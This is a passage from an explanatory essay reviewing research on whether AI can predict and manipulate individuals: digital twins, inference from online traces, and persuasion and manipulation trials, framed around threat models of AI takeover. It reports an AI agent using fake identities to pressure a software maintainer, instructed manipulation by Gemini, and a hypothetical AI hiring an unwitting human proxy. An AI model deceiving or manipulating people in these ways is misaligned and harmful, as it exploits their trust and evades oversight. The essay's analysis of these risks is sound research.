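The best-known digital twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and improvised follow-up questions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

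The first version of the paper, which used GPT-4o, reported that the twins were 85 percent accurate on the survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure was relative to how consistently participants gave the same answers themselves, and that twins given only demographic facts scored about 70 percent on the same scale. Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives their raw scores on 150 survey questions and two columns calculated from those scores.

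| Prediction | Answers matched | As a share of people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed between the commonest answer and people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| People themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

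Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics barely improved on guessing the most common answer, but two hours of conversation closed half the gap. A much shorter conversation might be enough, since twins given a random fifth of the transcript still matched 67.1 percent of the answers. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary of its facts lowered accuracy by less than a point, so the twins relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

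Some of this was simple retrieval. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely resembled the interview's, but participants had still happened to state the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. For about four in ten, the interview contained indirect evidence. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. For the other half or so, the interview offered no obvious basis for an answer.

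A conventional statistical program used demographic facts and people's other survey answers to predict 72.6 percent of their answers correctly, doing as well as the best twins. But it had to learn from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. The twins didn't, which would help a manipulator who wants to know how someone will respond to something nobody has yet tried.

The twins failed to predict people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for twins given demographic facts and 0.29 for twins given both the interview and the survey answers. Participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21, so there was some room for improvement. The twins' predictions were more calculating and money-maximising than people's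 actual choices, and the interviews did not correct this. People's accounts of their lives helped to predict their opinions but not what they did with money. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people.

### Why another study found so little

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started with a public data set in which more than 2,000 Americans had each answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes ranging from whether they would share a news article to how they felt about hiring by algorithm. For each twin, they gave GPT-4.1 all of the person's earlier answers and asked it the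 same new questions.

Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 7, a guess of 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale, so it scores 0.833. High scores are therefore easy to get, and even random answers averaged 0.629.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
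| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to the 14 demographic facts did not significantly improve the model's accuracy. It did help the model tell people apart slightly better. If people's answers and the twins' answers both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers would correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

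Accuracy and correlation can change independently because a twin may rank people correctly and still get their scores wrong. Suppose one woman rates her sense of having lost control at 2 out of 7 and another rates hers at 4. A model that guesses 3 for both is off by one point each time and gives no indication of which woman feels worse. A model that guesses 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it correctly predicts that the second woman feels worse. The second model would be more useful to a fraudster choosing whom to phone first.

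Both papers also report correlations, but they measure different things. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether the twins' answers predicted which people would give higher answers. In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues took one person at a time and checked whether the twin's answers predicted which questions that person would give higher answers to. Suppose Ann gives three questions 7, 6 and 2, and Bob gives them 7, 5 and 1. On the second measure, a program that guesses 7, 6 and 2 for everybody has a correlation of 1 with Ann and 0.99 with Bob, because its guesses match which statements people generally agree with, even though they contain no information about how Ann differs from Bob.

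The tests also differed in subject matter. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a social survey from an interview about people's lives and opinions, and from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues' new studies often had little in common with the 500 earlier questions. This suggests that a twin is good at predicting a person's other opinions on familiar subjects but poor at predicting their reactions to something different, which are often what a manipulator needs to know.

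Better models may explain some of the gap, although when Peng and colleagues tried others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, no version had a correlation above 0.232. They had also found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the real people. Park and colleagues found the opposite in a similar check with Claude Opus 5.5. Twins with both the interview and survey answers matched the real person 73 percent of the time and the model with no personal data 64 percent of the time. Nobody has yet tested the newest models on Peng and colleagues' questions using Park and colleagues' interviews, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from easier questions.

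Peng and colleagues' twins did particularly badly when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and tended to choose that answer. They were also less accurate for poorer and less educated people. Emotions seem harder to predict than opinions. In Qadri and colleagues' study of public health posters, a Llama model trained on other people's reactions came within two points of a person's rating 83 to 88 percent of the time for concern, motivation and similar measures, but 71 percent of the time for emotions such as guilt and fear. A con artist would notice these weaknesses, since he often relies on motives that his victims are ashamed of.

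### Predicting a shopper's next click

Digital twins mostly answer questions. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict what people do, using 31,865 shopping sessions by 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to share their data. At each step, a model received the text and layout of the current page and everything the shopper had done so far in that session. It then had to predict the shopper's exact next action, such as clicking a particular link, typing specific text or leaving.

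The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86 percent of the time. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on other sessions raised its accuracy from 4.25 to 17.26 percent. For each action, the training data included an explanation that another AI had made up afterward.

A program that always predicted that the shopper was about to leave would have been right about 14 percent of the time, if the test sessions resembled the rest. That is better than any of the models did without special training and not far behind the best one with it. The estimate comes from the whole data set, in which 27,433 sessions ended with the shopper leaving without buying anything. The test ignored the first action of each session, which leaves about 199,100 actions to predict.

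However, the scoring was strict. A model that predicted a woman would open the second pair of boots on the page got no credit if she opened the third. The study also had no noise ceiling, an estimate of the best achievable accuracy, because a shopper who sees a page again already knows what is on it. Shoppers may choose between similar boots almost at random. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had information about the shoppers only from the current session. The study does show that a model that converses fluently may still predict a stranger's next click poorly, but selling that person boots may not require predicting it.

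A record of someone's behaviour doesn't help a model that draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), GPT-4o wrote summaries of articles, and 30 people edited them to suit a particular audience. One version of the system kept notes on each person's preferences. It correctly noted that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but kept writing summaries that were just as long.

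### A model trained to predict individuals

General-purpose chatbots may be poor at predicting individuals because their developers never trained them to do it. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo et al., November 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained specifically for this task. The team started with Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained it on data that included about 1.07 million answers and choices from questionnaires, personal essays, blogs and social media. Chiron had to predict answers that the researchers had removed from a person's record while also estimating where that person stood on 109 psychological scales, such as anxiety and conscientiousness.

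In the main test, Chiron saw part of a new person's record and predicted the rest. It was right 50.4 percent of the time, averaged over 29 datasets. GPT-6 Sol scored 41.8 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 40.2 percent and the original Qwen model 38.2 percent, all without reasoning before they answered. The paper's headline claim is an improvement of up to 28.4 percent, but that is over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the weakest of the three leading models tested. The improvement over GPT-6 Sol is 8.6 percentage points.

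Some of those points probably come from familiarity with the data rather than insight into people. Chiron's biggest lead was in judging whether Reddit posts showed low self-esteem, where it was right 88 percent of the time and the next best model 48 percent. Training on similar posts teaches a model the labeling conventions of that collection, which are useful only there. On four questionnaires that Ye and colleagues left out of the prediction training, Chiron scored 39.1 percent and GPT-6 Sol 37.0. Three of the four still weren't new to Chiron, because its training on psychological scales had used them.

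The paper does not report how often people give the same answers when asked these questions again, or how well always predicting the most common answer would do. Without those figures, we can't tell whether 50.4 percent is close to the best achievable score or barely better than a simple guess. As with Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, the gains were largest on material that resembled the training data.

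### What online traces reveal

The twins in these studies were modeled on people who cooperated by giving interviews or filling in long questionnaires. A manipulator may have only what the target has left online.

The classic studies used Facebook likes, which were public by default at the time. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013) collected the likes, personal details and psychological test results of about 58,000 American volunteers. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the details and test results from the likes. Given one gay man and one straight man, their model picked out the gay man 88 percent of the time. Accuracy was 85 percent for telling Democrats from Republicans, but only 60 percent for telling people whose parents had separated before they turned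 21 from people whose parents hadn't. Few of the clues were obvious. Fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) then compared such a model with people's friends. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.56 with people's own answers to a personality test, compared with 0.49 for friends and relatives who filled in a short questionnaire about them. The model needed about 10 likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 300 to match a husband or wife. A correlation of 0.56 would let it pick the more extraverted of two people about 69 percent of the time. The model had only a list of likes, yet it described people slightly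 better than friends who had dealt with them for years. This is a problem for the third premise, that what is not written down can be learned only by observing or dealing with people.

Facebook has since restricted outsiders' access to likes, but language models can work from ordinary posts and don't need thousands of labelled examples. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer facts such as their age, income, occupation and where they lived. In one example, the clue to a user's location was a complaint about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess matched the answers of people who had read the same comments about 85 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost. That score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human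 readers, not how often either was right about the user.

It is harder to infer people's character from their posts than to infer their circumstances. Ye and colleagues also tested how well models could estimate people's psychological test scores from their writing. Across five collections of essays and posts, the average correlation was 0.39 for Chiron and between 0.32 and 0.35 for the other models. All the models did fairly well at estimating people's anxiety from what they wrote about the Covid pandemic, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.64. For personality estimates from Reddit posts, the average correlation was 0.28 for Chiron and 0.26 for GPT-6 Sol, about half of what Youyou and colleagues had achieved with likes. The studies used different people and different amounts of data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that general skill with language can't replace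 training on the right records.

Facts about a person are probably more useful to a manipulator than personality scores. A caller who knows a woman's bank, her employer and her son's name can pretend to be from the bank's fraud department whether or not she is an extravert. Whether tailoring a message to someone's personality makes it more persuasive is a separate question. None of these methods works on people who leave few traces, such as the many social media users who never post.

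### Lives that rich records failed to predict

More data or better models might fix all these failures, but the Fragile Families Challenge gives reason for doubt, at least for predictions over years. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) reports its results. The challenge used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth and had recorded almost 13,000 variables about them by the time the child was nine. Researchers had visited homes, interviewed parents and tested the children. The organisers gave these records to 160 teams and asked them to predict six things about the families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams trained their models on the true outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on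 families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone).

Perfect predictions would score 1, and guessing the average for every family would score 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills. For the other four outcomes, including eviction and job loss, they scored about 0.05. Complicated machine learning methods did only slightly better than a basic statistical model with four variables, mostly facts about the mother when the child was born. The teams tended to make similar mistakes about the same families, which suggests that the families and the records limited accuracy more than the methods did.

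Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They interviewed 40 of the families at length, and combined what they heard with a standard way of dividing up prediction error. If *Y* is the outcome, *X* is what the records contain and *f*(*X*) is a model's prediction, the average squared error is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

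The second term on the right is learning error, which arises because the model hasn't found the best prediction that the records allow. It shrinks with more families to learn from or better methods. The first term is irreducible error, the variation that remains among families whose records are identical. No model can remove it unless someone adds more information about each family to the records.

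Irreducible error has several sources, and only some of them support the sceptic's argument. Nobody recorded some of the influences on a child's grades, such as an aunt who helps with homework. Others were recorded only crudely, perhaps as a single rating of a mother's health. A system that could ask the family, or read its messages, would learn about these, so they support the sceptic's view that the available records are not enough. But other causes hadn't happened yet at the time of the last interview. If a father dies when his daughter is 12, neither an AI nor a human manipulator could have learned of it by observing the family when she was nine, however closely they looked.

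The challenge also required much harder predictions than most manipulation does. Entrants had to predict events six years ahead that depended on landlords, employers and illness as much as on the families themselves. Someone who wants a clerk to approve a form today only needs to predict what the clerk will do in the next few minutes.

### Chaos and steering

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues from chaos theory that some human behaviour would be unpredictable even to an unlimited intelligence with excellent data. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the system 1,000 times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring it a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by only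 about twenty days. Weather behaves rather like this. Forecasts are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical average for that place.

Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond to what it said, which would make it harder to gain "precise, long-term control" over them.

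They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Neurons that behave chaotically under some conditions behave regularly under others, and the brain might average out their disorder before it affects what anyone does. Much human behaviour is very regular. A commuter may take the same bus to work every weekday for 20 years, even if some of her neurons behave chaotically. Averages are also often predictable in chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast London's weather on 14 July far in advance, but July there is reliably warmer than January. So even if the argument is right about individuals, a system could still predict how many people in a thousand will fall for a trick.

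Readers of the essay raised a different objection, that someone who can keep steering a system doesn't need to predict it far ahead. One reader used the essay's own example of pinball, in which a good player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute but keeps it where the flippers can reach it. Similarly, an error that doubles every day grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten days if nobody intervenes, but never exceeds 2 if someone checks every day and cuts it back to 1. Another reader observed that people already manipulate one another without being able to predict each other's thoughts.

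To steer someone, however, a manipulator has to see how she is responding, have a reliable way of influencing her, and stay in contact with her. One reader suggested that if chaos in a person's mind made constant corrections necessary, a retreat in the countryside would free her from the influence. Other people can also counteract it, as when a sister tells Mrs Jones that her new friend on the internet sounds like a swindler. These obstacles give more protection the longer the scheme has to last. A plan that needs an official to stay loyal for five years gives her many chances to drift away or talk to somebody, but a caller who wants someone to read out a security code has to steer her for only about ten minutes.

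## Persuading people the system has never met

A system that predicts individuals badly may still be able to manipulate them, just as a swindler may get a victim's money without being able to guess what she will say next. A more direct test is to have language models talk to strangers and measure whether the strangers change their minds or take the intended action. The main trials since 2024 have involved nearly 100,000 people.

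### Persuasion and manipulation

Most of these trials measured persuasion of any kind. The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject.

In a clear case of manipulation in Hong Kong in early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup sent criminals about 25 million dollars after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee may have reasoned sensibly, but from false evidence.

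Other cases are open to dispute. Suppose a doctor tells a smoker that he may not live to see his daughter's wedding. The warning is true and relevant, but she mentions the wedding because it will frighten him. Akbulut and colleagues list appeals to fear as a manipulative cue, though many people would say the doctor was only doing her job.

The distinction concerns the method, and one system can use either. Chatbots have talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

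### The first trials

The trial that drew the most attention to the subject tested whether an AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of chat. A comparison group chatted with the model about a neutral topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

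Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would resist evidence. The result suggests that many believers had never heard a detailed answer to their own arguments. It doesn't show that the model was better than a person at giving such an answer, because nobody in the comparison group talked to a well-informed human.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans hold short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without them, its lead was small enough to be due to chance. The human opponents were ordinary participants with no special skill,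 and the study did not measure whether changes in opinion lasted.

### Facts and personal details

A large trial suggests that a chatbot doesn't need to know its listener to be persuasive, contrary to what Salvi and colleagues' much smaller trial seemed to show. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points.

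The models were more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told to supply plenty of facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some approaches that rely more on understanding the listener did worse than that basic instruction, including reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask about people's own experiences and listen sympathetically. Across the eight approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

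Personal details added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using them added more than one. The researchers tried telling the model what the participant already thought and why, training models on conversations labelled with facts such as age and party, and using a separate program that took all this into account when choosing replies. But even the models without a profile could read what the participant typed and respond to it. The trial therefore shows that a profile prepared in advance adds little to a conversation about politics. It doesn't show the same for fraud, where the fraudster may need to know which bank to impersonate.

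These findings are relevant to the first premise, that manipulating people takes an accurate model of how they respond, because the AI systems seem to have succeeded mainly by knowing a lot about housing, immigration and taxes. A sceptic can accept this but argue that opinions on policy are a special case. Voters often know little about an issue and have no strong reason to resist new information, whereas hearing 25 facts won't persuade a clerk to approve an invoice she suspects is forged.

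### What practice on people added

The commercial models in these trials had not learned from text alone, since their developers had also trained them with human ratings. The open models in the 2025 trial come closest to a test of learning from text alone. The researchers trained them to hold ordinary conversations, using 100,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection written by ChatGPT. One of the smallest models, Llama-3.1-8B, shifted opinion by about 6 points before the researchers had given it any practice at persuading people. The test is imperfect, because some of what ChatGPT had learned from human raters could have reached the model through those examples.

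The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations in which participants had recorded their opinions before and after talking to GPT-4o. This copy, called a reward model, learned to predict from a conversation so far how much the person would change their mind. Each time the chatbot replied, it first wrote at least 12 candidate answers, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

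Choosing among candidate answers raised the persuasive effect of the open models by 2.3 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate answers were too alike for the choice to matter much. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect.

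So records of dealing with people were valuable, especially to a weak model, as the sceptic would expect. But Llama had not dealt with any of those people itself and benefited from experience that GPT-4o had gathered. This fits Cotra's reply to Lee that an AI could learn from work others had already recorded. Gathering the experience was also quick, because a program can hold thousands of conversations at once. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 conversations would have taken almost a year if held one after another.

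### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants in Britain, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten policies, except for a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

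The human persuaders were selected for skill or experience. The researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

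| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

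The AI systems were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers didn't train them further, but told them to use the fact-heavy approach that had worked best in the 2025 trial. That instruction gave the models some benefit from earlier experiments on people.

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its effect was indistinguishable from that of the coached debating champions. The AI's lead is therefore not evidence of a superhuman grasp of people. But matching champions at human speed still makes it a very good persuader, and nothing outside an experiment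 would force it to write that slowly.

The humans were no more persuasive when they took a more personal approach than when they relied on facts. In 71 percent of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. The AI's lead over them in those conversations was 6 points.

It is hard to say whether persuading someone with many factual claims is rational persuasion. Each claim is a reason that the listener could examine, but nobody can examine 37 of them in a 14-minute chat. In the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. In the 2025 trial, telling one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. But the models' persuasiveness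 didn't seem to come from lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

### From opinions to money, and over time

People may change their opinion without acting on it. In earlier work on political action, the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a different approach in their fourth experiment, which measured donations. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves.

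Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Donating is real behaviour, but the canvassers normally work face to face, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

The effects faded. In September 2026, about ten months after most of the conversations on policy, the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. For donations, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. In the conspiracy trial, the effect did not fade over two months, so the rate may depend on the subject. One possible reason is that people regularly hear new arguments about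 immigration, while someone who gave up a conspiracy theory may never again hear a detailed defence of it.

This fading hardly matters to a manipulator who needs a signature today. One who needs a population to stay convinced would have to keep the conversations going, and no one has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

### Trials of manipulation

Researchers can't ethically do people serious harm to test whether a chatbot could, so experiments on manipulation use small stakes and explain the deception afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative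 tactics in one version, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

Gemini was most effective on investments. Compared with the cards, chatting with either version made people more likely to change their minds in the direction it promoted and to stake a small bonus on their choice. On public policy, both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and led more people to agree to sign a petition, but they didn't significantly increase donations. On health, the results were weak and mixed. The version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but the other was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

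Gemini used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies on public policy when instructed to and in 8.8 percent when it was not. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on people. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were even associated with less change. That doesn't prove such appeals backfire, since Gemini may have used them when people were already resisting. But the study gives little support to the idea that adding recognisable manipulation to ordinary argument makes a chatbot much more effective.

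The study compared Gemini with cards, so it can't show how Gemini compares with a human con artist. It also found that people in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. Uneven training text might partly explain this, but so might different attitudes to AI or to online studies.

Other experiments come closer to what criminals do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into groups and sent each group a different kind of email. For one group, an AI system looked up each person online and wrote the email without human help. Fifty-four percent of this group clicked on the link. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary junk mail. The system had never dealt with these people and had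 only the information it found about them online. The experiment doesn't show how much the personal details mattered and how much was due to good writing. Clicking on a link is also just the first step in a fraud, and victims have more chances to become suspicious at later steps, such as typing in a password.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, examined romance scams, in which criminals befriend people by text for weeks before asking for money. In a small experiment, participants exchanged messages for a week with human operators and an AI agent, without knowing which was which. They trusted the AI more, and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the humans. The exact percentages mean little with so few participants, and the request was harmless. Still, the AI apparently gained people's trust within a week, which is some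 evidence against Lee's claim that an AI is at a huge disadvantage because it starts with no friends.

An AI can also invent people who appear to support it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept into a program. The maintainer refused, and we can't infer from one case how often such attempts would work. But an agent that needs this particular maintainer's approval can't try someone else instead.

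### People with something to lose

The participants in nearly all these studies had agreed to take part, and most were paid for their attention. Outside a study, most people would stop reading long before they had seen 37 claims about housing policy. Both teams led by Hackenburg acknowledge this. The 2026 paper adds that when the aim is to influence large numbers of people, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

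Participants also had little reason to resist. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They objected that in many experiments being persuaded costs people nothing, or costs them a bonus that goes to charity, which people often give to willingly. This applies equally to the later experiment with Save the Children, since someone who gives 50 pence of a bonus to the charity has not seriously harmed her own interests.

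*AI is not normal technology*, an online reply to their essay, calls the prediction baseless and says that evidence is already falsifying it. The reply cites the debates with GPT-4, but participants in those debates gave up only an opinion. It also cites deaths by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. Lives were at stake in these cases, but it is very hard to establish how far a chatbot caused what someone did, particularly if that person was already ill or in distress. The cases are good reason to worry about vulnerable users, but they include no comparison with human persuaders, so they don't show that AI is better than a trained human at making people harm themselves.

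The week-long experiment on romance scams is closer to the right kind of evidence, because it compared an AI with human operators and asked people to do something for a stranger. A real test of the prediction would require participants to risk something they would hate to lose. No ethics committee would allow that, so the prediction may go untested until criminals try it.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could still do serious harm, because their prediction allows for AI that is exactly as good as a trained fraudster. Trained fraudsters already persuade people to hand over their savings, but their number is limited. If a fraudster can befriend 20 people at a time and 1 percent of them pay, he needs five groups on average to find one victim. A program with the same skill that talks to 100,000 people would find about 1,000.

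### Asking in person

Lee ranked face-to-face conversation above the telephone, and the telephone above text. The best-known evidence for his ranking comes from *Ask in person: You're less persuasive than you think over email* (2017), by Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns. They had 45 people each ask ten strangers to fill in a short questionnaire. Some asked in person and others by email, using the same words. Asking in person was about 34 times as effective. The people who sent emails had been about as confident of success as those who asked in person. The senders knew their request was honest, but the recipients saw only a stranger's email with a link in it.

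This result is compatible with a chatbot that raises three times as much as professional canvassers, because the two studies measure different things. The emails had to win the attention of people who were busy with something else and had good reason to suspect a trick, while the participants in the donation experiment were already in the chat, waiting for the next message. Lee seems to be right that a stranger is much easier to ignore in writing than in person. But the trials suggest that he is wrong about what happens once people are listening, at least when the persuader's case rests on facts.

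A manipulator that can use anyone's help could make up for a 34-to-1 disadvantage by sending 34 times as many emails, which costs almost nothing. Sending more emails wouldn't help if it needed a particular official who deletes messages from strangers.

Voice and video might give an AI some of the advantages of being there in person, but the evidence so far comes from human speakers and suggests modest gains. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one large study in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and another in which sympathetic listening during video conversations did not make them more persuasive. They also warn that rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more in settings their experiments did not cover, such as courtrooms and negotiations.

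For a fraudster, though, the main use of a face or a voice is to pass as somebody the victim already trusts. Arup's employee had reportedly been suspicious of the first email but stopped worrying after seeing what looked like familiar colleagues on the call. Human criminals arranged that fraud, and the call didn't require an AI that could respond to people in real time. But it shows how a caller who is a stranger to the victim can exploit the victim's trust in someone else. This matters because all the persuaders in the 2026 experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. An AI that argues better than a debating champion may still be less persuasive to a woman than her sister or her doctor, unless she mistakes it for one of them.

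Some people will insist on a meeting, like the local officials in Lee's story about the AI with a trillion dollars. An AI with money could hire a representative who believes the employer is an ordinary company. The official would then get the in-person meeting that Lee thinks officials need, and the AI would only have to persuade the representative, who answered a job advertisement and wanted to be persuaded.

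## What interaction adds, and whether it must be physical

The chatbots in these trials relied mostly on what they had learned beforehand. A sceptic can accept the results and still argue that a system with only records will fall short when it needs something nobody has written down. The third premise is that it can learn such things only by observing or dealing with people, and the fourth is that this learning is slow and needs people's cooperation. Observing and dealing with people are alternatives in the third premise, but they are not equally useful for changing what people do.

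### A letter that seems to work

Suppose a charity has sent 2,000 letters asking for money, half of them emotional and half plain.

| | Emotional letter | Plain letter |
|---|---|---|
| Past donors | 160 of 800 gave (20%) | 40 of 200 gave (20%) |
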